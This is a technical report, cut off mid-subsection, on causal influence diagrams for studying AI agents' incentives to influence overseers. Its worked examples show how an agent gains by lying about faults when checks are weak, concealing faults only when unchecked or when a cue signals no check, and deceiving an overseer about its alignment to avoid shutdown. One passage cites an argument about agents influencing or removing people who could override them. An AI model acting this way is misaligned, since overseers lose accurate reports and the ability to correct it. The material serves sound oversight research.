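# Causal influence diagrams and an AI agent's incentives to influence its overseer

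## How a diagram represents an agent, an overseer and what each knows

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what a decision-maker chooses, what it knows when it chooses, what the choice can affect and what counts as success. AI safety researchers draw CIDs to work out what an AI system, which they call an agent, gains by behaving one way or another. They are particularly concerned with what an agent can gain by changing what its overseer knows or decides. An overseer is any person or system that can stop, correct, approve or score the agent.

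*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an example in which a human overseer can shut down an agent while it works on a task. The agent is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and the agent knows which it is but the overseer does not. The agent then either helps humans or does not. An aligned agent gains 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, while an unaligned agent loses 1 for helping and gains 1 for not helping. Either type also gains 10 if the overseer leaves it running and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. The overseer gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned agent or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 otherwise.

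If the overseer could see the agent's type directly, it would shut down every unaligned agent. An agent's highest possible average utility across the two types would then be 1, with 11 when aligned and −9 when unaligned. If the overseer instead sees only behaviour and shuts down agents that do not help, an unaligned agent can stay on by helping, which lowers its utility by 2. The highest average then rises to 10, entirely because the overseer does not know the agent's type.

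Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single diagram took the place of awkward decision-tree work. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (journal version Koller and Milch, 2003), extended the diagrams to several decision-makers with separate interests, largely to save computation. If a row of landowners decide in turn what to build along a new road, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially.

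Analysts had used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) used them to study which parts of its surroundings an AI system has an incentive to observe or control. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, "invert the perspective" by using the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do.

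### Nodes, edges and paths

The diagram of the shutdown case has five nodes. The agent's action $A$ and the overseer's decision $H$ are decision nodes, which papers draw as rectangles. Each party's payoff is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond or octagon. The agent's type $T$ is a chance node, meaning that no decision-maker in the diagram chooses it.

What an edge means depends on where it ends. An edge into a chance or utility node shows causal influence. An edge into a decision node is an information link, often a dotted line, and shows what the decision-maker knows at the moment of choosing. So $T \to A$ means that the agent knows its own type, and $A \to H$ that the overseer sees what the agent did. All three variables have edges into the agent's utility. Only $T$ and $H$ have edges into the overseer's, because the overseer's payoff depends on making the right call and on nothing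 else. If 1 stands for aligned, helps and leaves running, and −1 for the opposites, the payoffs are

$$U_{\text{agent}} = T \cdot A + 10H, \qquad U_{\text{overseer}} = T \cdot H.$$

The diagram has no edge from $T$ to $H$ because the overseer does not know the type. The agent's opportunity to influence the overseer depends on this ignorance. The edges also never form a loop, so nobody can observe a consequence of a choice before making that choice.

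A directed path is a series of edges that all point the same way, and causal influence travels only along such paths. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* notes that influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The overseer's decision meets this condition through the path $A \to H \to U_{\text{agent}}$, but the agent's type does not. An unaligned agent in this diagram cannot make itself aligned, though it can change what its behaviour reveals.

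### Models, policies and what would have happened

The graph leaves out the numbers. Changing the 10 in the agent's payoff to 0.1 would not change the graph, but the agent would no longer benefit overall from fooling the overseer. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the graph alone is often enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives, but working out how much an agent gains also requires the numbers.

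A structural causal influence model (SCIM) gives each chance and utility node a function that sets the node's value from its parents, the nodes with edges into it, and from a random input that stands for whatever the diagram omits. The model also gives the probabilities of these random inputs. Decision nodes have no function until a decision-maker provides one, called a policy. A policy gives a decision, or a probability for each decision, for each possible observation. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

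Suppose the overseer leaves an agent running if it helps and shuts it down otherwise. The agent has four deterministic policies. Always helping is optimal and yields 10 on average, compared with 1 for helping only when aligned, −1 for helping only when unaligned, and −10 for never helping.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, it removes every edge pointing into that variable, and researchers write it as $do(A = 1)$. Setting a variable differs from observing it. If the agent's policy is to help only when aligned, an overseer who observes help can be certain that the agent is aligned. If an engineer forces the agent to help, the odds that it is aligned remain even.

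Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case that went differently. Add some noise to the example: one time in ten the overseer misreads the agent's behaviour, taking help for its absence or the reverse. An agent helps, and the overseer shuts it down. Would the agent have stayed on if it had not helped? Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the standard procedure:

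1. Use the observation to update the probabilities of the random inputs. Here the overseer must have misread.
2. Intervene to set the variable in question, $A = -1$.
3. Run the altered model forward. The overseer misreads again, sees help where there was none, and leaves the agent running.

The answer is yes, whereas under the plain intervention $do(A = -1)$, which uses no knowledge of the particular case, the probability of a shutdown is 90%.

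The notation $H_a$ stands for the value $H$ would have taken had the decision been $a$. Everitt and colleagues also nest such values to trace an effect along one path at a time. For example, they ask how often a user would click on the ordinary post if a different post had shaped the user's opinions. The same method applies to the overseer, again leaving out misreadings. An unaligned agent that does not help gets $1 - 10 = -9$. If its action stays the same but the overseer makes the decision it would have made after seeing help, the payoff becomes $1 + 10 = 11$. This 20-point difference is the value of the agent's influence through the overseer alone. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses comparisons of this kind.

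### What one variable reveals about another

An overseer can infer a cause from its effect, as when someone sees smoke and concludes there is a fire. A test called d-separation uses the graph to determine when learning one variable can reveal nothing about another, given what the observer already knows. The test considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks each path for three patterns.

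Everitt and colleagues illustrate a chain with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar sets off an alarm that prompts a security company to call. The call is evidence of a burglar, but someone who already knows whether the alarm went off learns nothing more about the burglar from the call, because knowing the middle variable in a chain blocks the path.

In a *fork*, one variable affects two others, as when a person's physical activity affects both their step count and their fitness. The step count is therefore evidence about fitness, although it does not cause it. Knowing the activity blocks this path too.

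*Collider.* A small earthquake can also set off the alarm. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, and the path between them starts out blocked. Once someone learns that the alarm went off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Knowing the middle of a collider, or anything downstream of it such as the call, opens the path.

Two variables are d-separated when what the observer knows blocks every path between them. Given that knowledge, they are then independent in every model that fits the graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model, though it may not be the one being studied. Results about incentives have the same asymmetry. A graph can rule out an incentive in every model, or it can admit the incentive, which means that some choice of functions and probabilities would produce it.

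Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends calorie intake from a fitness tracker. The step count is useful to the system, but an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count alone is not, because the only path from the estimate to the user's activity goes through the step count. By the same reasoning, an overseer who has read an agent's log learns nothing more about the agent from a summary made only from that log.

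In the shutdown case, the d-separation test cannot determine whether the overseer learns anything about the agent's type from its action, because that depends on the agent's policy. An edge joins the type to the action, so the two are never d-separated. Some policies make the action perfect evidence of the type, but a policy of always helping makes it no evidence at all.

### Two ways to draw the overseer

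The overseer followed a fixed rule in the search for an optimal policy above, so $H$ need not be a decision node for that search. Koller and Milch point out that a decision rule has the same form as the probability table of a chance node, so fixing a player's rule turns their decision into a chance node.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) draws the overseer this way from the start. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation, which affects the chance that the person asks it to shut down. Because the request is a chance node, the person may follow any policy. The analysis does not need them to be rational, so they may be tired, gullible or inconsistent. The diagram can be used to answer questions about the agent: which policy is best against such an overseer, and whether any of that policy's advantage comes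 through its effect on the request.

The agent's incentives can depend on how the modeller assumes the overseer decides. *The Off-Switch Game (2016)* considers a robot that is unsure whether an action is good for a human who can switch it off. If the human chooses rationally, the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch, because the human's choice, unlike a random shutdown, carries information about whether the action is worth taking.

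A chance node, however, has a fixed function, so an overseer modelled as one cannot adapt. If every agent starts helping in order to stay on, the overseer in the model still treats help exactly as before. The modeller also can't find out what the overseer would do with full knowledge just by adding the edge $T \to H$, because a chance node with a new parent needs a new function, which the modeller would have to invent. If the overseer is instead a decision node with a utility to maximise, the modeller can add the information link and solve the model again to find the new behaviour. The definitions of signalling and deception compare the overseer's behaviour with and without that link.

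With two decision nodes, the problem becomes a game. Hammond and colleagues call the causal version of Koller and Milch's diagrams a causal game. Which policy is optimal for one player now depends on the other player's policy. A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any alternative while the other players' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest.

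Ward and colleagues reach an equilibrium of the shutdown game in a few steps. They start with an agent that helps only when aligned. The overseer's best response is to shut down agents that do not help, and the agent's best response to that is always to help. The overseer then learns nothing from the agent's help. But because the agent is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, leaving it on and shutting it down both give the overseer an average payoff of zero. Shutting down only agents that do not help is therefore still a best response, and the two policies are in equilibrium. If most agents were unaligned, the overseer would do better to shut down helpful ones too, and the policies would no longer be in equilibrium.

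The same payoffs support a stranger equilibrium, in which no agent helps and the overseer would shut down only an agent that did. Games often have several equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium does not select among them. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a review by Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), draws a case of military deterrence in two ways, with the adversary's attack first as a chance node and then as a decision. The second diagram also requires the adversary's utilities, and the game has eight equilibria. Claims about causal games therefore tend to concern every equilibrium, or one that the analyst names.

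The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the players know about it. Suppose the players are in the strange equilibrium and an engineer forces the agent to help exactly when it is aligned. An overseer who does not know about the change shuts down every aligned agent and spares every unaligned one, scoring −1 each time, while an overseer who knows about it reverses the rule and scores 1. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases where some players see an intervention before choosing their policies and others do not.

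An overseer may thus need to know the agent's policy as well as its action, though this is not true of every game. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice may secretly poison a tree that blocks her view, and her neighbour Bob, who sees only whether the tree looks sick, decides whether to call a tree doctor. Bob can decide well without knowing how likely Alice is to use poison, because her action affects the tree's fate only through the sickness he can see. In the shutdown game, by contrast, the overseer's best decision depends on the agent's type, which stays hidden, and how much an act of help reveals about that type depends on which agents would have helped.

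## Proofs about one agent facing an overseer with fixed behaviour

If an overseer follows a fixed rule, its decision is a chance node and only the agent makes a choice. The agent's incentives then depend only on which of its policies has the highest expected utility, and nobody has to predict how the overseer will adapt. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines several kinds of incentive for these single-decision diagrams and proves which graphs can produce each kind.

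A graphical criterion is a rule for judging a decision problem from its nodes and edges alone. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that such a rule is sound if every incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every model on that graph. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model on that graph has it. Improving on a criterion that is both sound and complete requires knowing more than the graph.

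### A fault report and a check

The example used throughout this section, including its numbers, is this report's own. An agent operates a machine that has a fault with probability 0.3. The agent sees whether there is a fault and then reports "fine" or "fault" to the overseer. Separately, a check reveals any fault to the overseer with probability $q$. The overseer stops the agent if the agent reports "fault" or the check reveals a fault, and otherwise lets it continue.

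The agent gets 10 if it continues. If the overseer stops it, it gets 0 after reporting "fault" and −20 after reporting "fine". Under the overseer's rule, the agent gets −20 only when the check catches a false report.

Let $F$ be the fault, $D$ the report, $C$ the result of the check, $H$ the overseer's decision and $U$ the agent's utility. The diagram has edges from $F$ to $D$ and $C$, from $D$ and $C$ to $H$, and from $D$ and $H$ to $U$.

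When the machine has no fault, "fine" earns 10 and "fault" earns 0. When it has one, "fault" earns 0 and "fine" earns, on average,

$$(1-q)\cdot 10 + q\cdot(-20) = 10 - 30q.$$

Candour about a fault therefore pays if $q$ is above 1/3. Below that, the agent does best by reporting "fine" every time.

### What the agent needs to know

An observation is *material* if the agent does worse without it. Let $\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in a model $\mathcal M$, and let $\mathcal M_{X\not\to D}$ be the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision. Then $X$ is material if

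$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\not\to D}) < \mathcal V^*(\mathcal M).$$

When $q = 0.5$, an agent that can see the fault reports honestly and averages $0.7\cdot 10 + 0.3\cdot 0 = 7$. One that cannot see it does best by always reporting "fine", and averages $0.7\cdot 10 + 0.3\cdot(-5) = 5.5$. Seeing the fault raises the average by 1.5, so it is material. When $q = 0.1$, the agent always reports "fine" and averages 9.1 whether or not it can see the fault, so seeing it is immaterial.

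*Value of information* extends the idea to variables that the agent does not observe. A modeller tests for it by adding an information link from the variable to the decision and checking whether the new observation is material. The variable cannot lie downstream of the decision, because the new link would create a loop. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin first raises the player's average earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

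The check's result has value of information for the reporting agent. At $q = 0.5$, an agent that knew in advance which faults the check would catch would admit those and conceal the rest, raising its average from 7 to 8.5.

The graphical criterion for both properties uses d-separation. For an observation $X$, let $\mathbf Z$ be everything else the agent observes, and let $\mathbf U^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of its decision. Then $X$ is *nonrequisite* if the graph has the d-separation

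$$\mathbf U^D \perp X \mid \mathbf Z, D.$$

An observation $X$ is nonrequisite when it gives no further information about any utility the agent can affect, once the agent's decision and other observations are known. Otherwise $X$ is requisite. A graph admits value of information for a variable exactly when the variable would be requisite if the modeller added a link from it to the decision.

Without the check in the graph, the only path from the fault to the utility passes through the report, and knowing the report blocks it. The fault is nonrequisite, so the agent gains nothing by knowing about it. It earns 10 by reporting "fine" whether or not there is a fault. The fault is nonrequisite because of the graph's structure, so changing the payoffs or making faults rarer would not give the agent a reason to report truthfully. With the check, a second path runs from the fault through the check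 and the overseer's decision to the utility. Knowing the report does not block this path, so the fault is requisite.

The criterion is sound because d-separation guarantees independence. If $X$ is independent of the relevant utility given everything else the agent knows and does, each decision has the same expected utility whatever value $X$ takes, so the agent can choose just as well without knowing $X$. Other researchers had proved this by 2001.

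Completeness took longer to prove. If $X$ is not d-separated from the utility, the utility depends on $X$ in some model, but the agent may still have no use for $X$. Suppose the agent received a bonus of 5 on sunny days whatever it reported. Its utility would depend on the weather, but a forecast would never change its best report. Everitt and colleagues note that an earlier attempt at a proof overlooked this possibility. Their proof constructs, for every graph in which $X$ is requisite, a model in which the agent gets less utility without $X$.

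### The minimal reduction

The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is the graph left after removing every information link from a nonrequisite observation. In the reporting example, the minimal reduction lacks the link from the fault to the report when there is no check, and is the same as the original graph when there is one.

The criterion allows several links to be removed at once because, if each of several observations is d-separated from the utility given all the others, then all of them together are d-separated from it given those that remain. For example, an agent with two identical readings from one sensor can do without either, but it may not be able to do without both. The criterion keeps both links because each reading has its own open path to the fault even when the other reading is known, which makes both requisite.

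It follows that every single-decision model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. To build one, Everitt and colleagues take any optimal policy and fix one possible set of values for the nonrequisite observations. The new policy always acts as if it had seen those values. It has the same expected utility as the old one because the nonrequisite observations carry no further information about the utility. Several later proofs depend on this result.

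### What an optimal decision responds to

Value of information concerns how much an agent can earn. A *response incentive* concerns how it behaves. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, in some circumstances, setting $X$ to a different value would change the decision. In symbols, there is an intervention $do(X=x)$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the model's random inputs for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

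The policy stays fixed during this comparison. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. All of them must respond, because an agent with an optimal policy that ignores $X$ has no need to respond to it.

In the reporting example with $q = 0.5$, honest reporting is the only optimal policy. The agent reports "fine" when there is no fault, but if someone introduces a fault and leaves the policy alone, it reports "fault". There is therefore a response incentive on the fault. At $q = 0.1$, the only optimal policy is to always report "fine", so there is no response incentive on the fault, even though the graph is the same.

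A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. The soundness proof uses the fact that some optimal policy depends only on requisite observations. If no directed path from $X$ reaches the decision through those observations, that policy cannot respond to $X$, and one such policy is enough to rule out the incentive.

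For completeness, the proof needs a model in which ignoring $X$ is always costly. Everitt and colleagues build one from hidden signs. In a simple case, $S_0$ and $S_1$ are independent fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The agent chooses a number $D$ from −1, 0 and 1, and earns $D\cdot S_1$. It cannot see either sign. It does see $W = X\cdot S_0$, where $X$ is normally 1, and $O = S_0\cdot S_1$, which shows only whether the two signs agree. Multiplying the readings gives

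$$W\cdot O = S_0\cdot S_0\cdot S_1 = S_1,$$

so an agent that chooses $D = W\cdot O$ earns 1 every time. Now suppose someone sets $X$ to 0. The reading $W$ becomes 0 too, and the agent knows only whether the signs agree, which says nothing about $S_1$ alone. Any decision based on that knowledge earns 0 on average. If an optimal policy's decisions stayed the same under this intervention, it would have earned 0 on average without the intervention as well, but it earned 1. Every optimal policy must therefore respond to $X$.

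The agent in this model needs both readings, and $O$ is a collider, a common effect of the two signs. The full proof extends the construction to paths with any number of them by adding a sign and a reading for each collider.

### What the agent would like to control

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could earn more by choosing how that variable behaves. Formally, the agent may replace the function that sets $X$ with another function $g$ of the same inputs, which turns the model $\mathcal M$ into a new model $\mathcal M_g$, and may choose its policy to suit. Value of control is positive if some such $g$ gives

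$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_g) > \mathcal V^*(\mathcal M).$$

A graph admits it exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

When the path passes through the agent's own decision, control of $X$ can be useful because it improves the agent's information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives the example of a calorie recommender that would gain from better firmware in a fitness tracker, since a more accurate step count would improve its advice. Being useful as evidence is not enough to give a variable value of control. Dirty gym clothes suggest that their owner has been exercising, so seeing them could help the recommender, but making them dirty would not improve anyone's fitness.

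The proof of soundness again uses a policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. After any change to how $X$ behaves, some such policy is optimal. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to a utility node, that policy yields as much utility without the change, so the agent gains nothing from the change. The proof of completeness has two cases. If a path avoids the decision, the proof sets $X$ to 0 and has every later variable on the path copy it, so setting $X$ to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path passes through the decision, the proof uses the model of hidden signs but starts with $X = 0$. The agent then gains from setting $X$ to 1 because this restores the missing reading.

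In the reporting example without a check, the fault has no value of control. The agent earns 10 whether the machine works or not, so it would gain nothing from preventing faults. With a check, it would gain from preventing them. At $q = 0.5$, its average would rise from 7 to 10 if faults never occurred. It would gain the same 3 if it could make the check always miss.

The agent in the diagram has no means of doing either. The 2019 paper nevertheless used this definition, under the name *intervention incentive*, to identify which variables an agent has an incentive to control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that the definition counted outcomes no agent could bring about. By that definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, whether or not any of its moves could bring this about. The 2019 definition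 of an *observation incentive*, positive value of information, had a similar fault, since a pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if its altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues concluded that the old definitions overstated the incentives that shape what an agent does, and introduced control and response incentives to replace them.

Value of control, the older property, is still useful when a diagram is only an approximation. The 2019 paper notes that an agent may then reach a variable by a route the modeller left out, and cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code. Value of control identifies the variables that would need protection if such a route existed, including the check in the reporting example.

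### What the agent can gain by controlling

An *instrumental control incentive* requires both a reason to influence a variable and a means of doing so. As before, $X_d$ is the value of $X$ had the decision been $d$. Write $\mathcal U$ for the agent's total utility, and $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ for what that total would be if $X$ took the value $X_d$ while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects as usual. When the agent has seen the particular values $\mathbf o$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy gives

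$$\mathbb E[\,\mathcal U_{X_d} - \mathcal U \mid \mathbf o\,] \neq 0.$$

Carey and colleagues had earlier stated explicitly that some alternative decision $d$ must make the two expected utilities differ, but the 2021 definition leaves the choice of $d$ implicit.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the same comparison as an experiment with two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone changes the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

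A graph admits this incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. This criterion is sound because, without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so the two expected utilities are equal. To prove completeness, let every variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0.

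This criterion uses the original graph rather than the minimal reduction. The graph has no loops, so a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it and therefore cannot contain nonrequisite information links.

Under this criterion, a chess program has no control incentive on its opponent's resignation if its moves cannot affect whether the opponent resigns, even if it would benefit from the resignation. Likewise, the reporting agent has no control incentive on the check or the fault. It does have one on the overseer's decision, because its report affects that decision, which in turn affects the agent's utility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, interprets this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

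### Informing and misleading the overseer

In the reporting example, the control incentive on the overseer's decision is present whether the agent lies or tells the truth. When there is a fault and $q = 0.1$, the agent reports "fine" and earns 7 on average. If its report stayed the same but the overseer acted as it would have after a report of "fault", the overseer would stop the agent, which would then earn −20. The incentive is present because the agent's earnings differ between the two cases.

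At $q = 0.5$ the agent reports "fault", the overseer stops it, and it earns 0. If the report again stays the same but the overseer acts as it would have after "fine", the check misses the fault half the time, and the agent continues and earns 10. Otherwise it earns 0. The average is 5 rather than 0, so the incentive is present here too.

At $q = 0.5$, the agent's utility would be higher if the overseer acted as if the report had been "fine". Honest reporting is still optimal because a false report risks a penalty of 20, so the agent reports the fault despite how the overseer will respond. The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it covers effects that lower the agent's utility as well as effects that the agent seeks.

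| Chance that the check reveals a fault | Best policy | Average if the agent sees the fault | Average if it does not | Response incentive on the fault | Control incentive on the overseer's decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| No check in the graph | Always report "fine" | 10 | 10 | Ruled out by the graph | Present |
| 0.1 | Always report "fine" | 9.1 | 9.1 | Admitted, but absent | Present |
| 0.5 | Report honestly | 7 | 5.5 | Present | Present |
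| 1 | Report honestly | 7 | 1 | Present | Present |

Even a perfect check ($q = 1$) leaves the agent with a control incentive. A false report can no longer keep a faulty machine running, but when there is no fault, the agent still earns 10 by reporting "fine" and would lose 20 if it were stopped after that report. It still gains by influencing the overseer, but now it does so by telling the truth.

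A designer who tried to remove every control incentive on the overseer's decision would therefore also remove the reason for honest reports. An overseer usually wants the agent's report to affect its decision, provided that the report is accurate. Checking whether the agent also has a response incentive on the fault helps to distinguish informative influence from uninformative influence. At $q = 0.5$ the agent has both incentives and its report carries information about the fault, while at $q = 0.1$ it has only the control incentive and its report carries none. A response incentive does not guarantee honesty, however, because an agent whose payoffs led it to report "fault" only when there was no fault would also have one.

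Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a related argument about agents that treat their goals as settled and see no benefit in being corrected. Such an agent gains whenever people become less likely to override it. Clark argues that the disadvantages of each option to the agent, rather than this gain, determine whether it will comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people or remove them. In the reporting example, the check determines how much the agent loses by reporting falsely, and its better option switches from lying to honesty at $q = 1/3$.

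An agent can also mislead an overseer without having a control incentive. Suppose the overseer compiles a fault log from the agent's reports, and nothing in the diagram depends on the log. No path leads from the log to the agent's utility, so the agent has no control incentive on it. Yet at $q = 0.1$ the agent's reports leave the log empty, although 30% of cases involve a fault. Carey calls this kind of effect an *impact incentive*, which is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than some chosen distance from the value it would take under a baseline policy, such as honest reporting. A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable when both the variable and some utility node lie downstream of the decision. The log meets this condition, so checking only for control incentives would miss a side effect that leaves the overseer with false records.

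### Responding to a stop instruction and to a check

Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI system should have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. Carey similarly describes an obedience condition, which requires the system to respond to any shutdown instruction it receives.

The graph can show when an incentive to respond to an instruction is impossible. Suppose that an instruction to stop arrives at random, with no cause in the diagram, and affects only the agent's decision. The instruction is then nonrequisite, and the agent has an optimal policy that ignores it. To give the agent a reason to respond, a designer must connect the instruction to the agent's utility. The designer could penalise the agent for carrying on after an instruction, or make its utility depend on something the human knows and the instruction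 reveals. The robot in the off-switch game values the human's choice because that choice reveals such information.

An overseer would prefer that the agent's behaviour not depend on whether anyone is checking. Suppose that in the reporting example the overseer checks half of all cases, that a check always finds a fault, and that the agent can see whether a check is under way. The overall chance of catching a fault is still 0.5, but the agent's best policy is now to report a fault only when there is a check, which raises its average from 7 to 8.5. It conceals half of all faults, but no check ever catches it in a lie, so in the overseer's records it would appear to always tell the truth. By definition, the agent has a response incentive here, just as an obedient agent does.

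Hiding the check from the agent may not remove a response incentive on it, because an agent can have a response incentive on a variable it never observes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor sees each applicant's high school but not their race. If race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their later grades, the graph admits a response incentive on race. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs would remove that incentive.

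The reporting agent could respond in the same way to a sign of the check. Suppose it cannot see the check itself but sees a sign, such as an extra line in its instructions, that correctly indicates nine times in ten whether there is a check. After a sign of no check, the chance of being caught falls to 0.1, and reporting "fine" on a fault is worth 7. After a sign of a check, the chance is 0.9, and the agent does better by reporting the fault. The agent still conceals half of all faults and averages 8.05. To stop the agent from responding this way, the overseer must remove the sign as well, or make it so unreliable that the chance of a check never falls below 1/3.

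The graph also can show whether an agent responds, but not how. An agent that hurried to finish its task before a shutdown took effect would be responding to the instruction, though not as anyone intended. According to the working group, Everitt and colleagues therefore call for a more fine-grained analysis of when an agent responds appropriately.

### How much follows from a graph

A graph that admits an incentive shows that the incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. In the reporting example, the agent has a response incentive at both $q = 0.34$ and $q = 1$, but seeing the fault is worth only 0.06 to it at the lower value, compared with 6 at the higher. An agent trained on noisy data could easily miss an advantage of 0.06, but the definitions assume optimal policies and so treat the two cases alike.

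It is also not known how often an incentive is present when a graph admits it. Carey suggests that an argument like one used for d-separation might settle this. When two variables are not d-separated, they are dependent in almost all models on the graph, because independence requires the probabilities to cancel exactly. The reporting example shows that no equally strong result holds for response incentives in general. At $q = 0.1$, "fine" is better than "fault" by a clear margin in every case, so the incentive would still be absent after small changes to any of the probabilities or payoffs. Control incentives are harder to avoid, because they are absent only if two expected utilities are exactly equal for every alternative decision.

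Ruling out an incentive is more conclusive, but it may be less reassuring than it sounds. Carey and colleagues discuss a recommender rewarded for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts, and they warn that one variable can act as a proxy for another. For example, an agent's reward might depend on how persuasive an automatic grader finds its reports. If the overseer's beliefs have no path to that reward, the agent has no control incentive on them. But it will still learn to write reports that sway the overseer if the grader and the overseer find the same things persuasive.

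The theorems also cover only one decision, though that decision can represent the choice of a whole policy for a task with many steps. The analysis then does not show at which step an incentive arises. A modeller can instead study one decision at a time by fixing the policy for all the others, but the incentives then depend on those policies. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9-9. An agent that enters 9 first has a control incentive on the second digit, but an agent that enters 8 first does not, because the second digit then makes no difference.

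Carey shows that the negative results still hold with this complication. The single-decision criterion can be applied to one decision by treating all the others as chance nodes. If it rules out a response, control or impact incentive at that decision, no policy for the other decisions can create that incentive. In the lock example, the criterion allows the incentive, and whether it is present depends on the first digit.

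Fixing another party's policy is harder to justify when that party would adapt. Value of information compares an agent that sees a variable with one that does not, assuming everyone else behaves the same in both cases. The working group notes that an adversary who learns that an agent has gained information may become more cautious, and that the extra information can then leave the agent worse off. In the reporting example at $q = 0.1$, the agent reports "fine" whatever the state of the machine, and the overseer lets it continue unless the check contradicts the report. An overseer that could choose its own policy might check more often or stop relying on the reports, and either change could alter what the agent gains by lying.

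## Equilibrium analysis when the overseer also chooses

An overseer that chooses its own policy will revise it when the agent's behaviour changes, so an analyst has to work out both policies together. Ward and colleagues do this in the paper that introduced the shutdown game. They define an incentive to influence another player, narrow it to an incentive to signal, and narrow that to an incentive to deceive.

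Their definitions refer only to what the players do, because a causal game has no nodes for beliefs. They drew on *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which favours this kind of definition, called *functional*, because it doesn't require establishing what an AI system intends.

### From influence to deception

At an equilibrium, the agent has an *influence incentive* on a variable if some alternative policy meets two conditions. The alternative earns the agent less than its equilibrium policy while the other players keep their policies, and it leads to a different value of the variable once the others have adjusted to it, whichever best response they choose.

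In the shutdown game, the agent's payoff is $T \cdot A + 10H$ and the overseer's is $T \cdot H$. Ward and colleagues study the equilibrium in which the agent always helps and the overseer shuts down only agents that do not help.

The alternative is a "naive" agent that helps only when aligned, which earns less against the overseer's rule. If agents were naive, the overseer's best response would still be to shut down those that do not help, but that would be half of all agents. At the equilibrium it shuts down none, so the agent has an influence incentive on the overseer's decision.

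To test for a *signalling incentive*, the analyst builds a comparison game by adding an information link from the hidden variable to the overseer's decision. The agent has a signalling incentive about that variable if it has an influence incentive on the overseer's decision in the original game but has none at any equilibrium of the comparison game. When the overseer can see the type, its best response is $H = T$ whatever the agent does. The influence disappears, so the agent has a signalling incentive about its type. (At this step Ward and colleagues once swap the two types and write that the overseer can shut down the agent whenever it is aligned. Their formula is correct.)

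The name is slightly misleading because an agent that always helps signals nothing about its type. Ward and colleagues note that their definition also covers an incentive not to signal.

A *deception incentive* is a signalling incentive where the overseer would decide differently if it could see the variable. More precisely, the overseer's equilibrium decision would not be a best response if it saw the variable and the agent kept its equilibrium policy. In the shutdown game, the overseer leaves every agent running, but it would shut down the unaligned half if it could see each agent's type.

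### When the overseer is indifferent

At this equilibrium, the overseer is indifferent between leaving helpful agents running and shutting them down. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own and show how much depends on this indifference.

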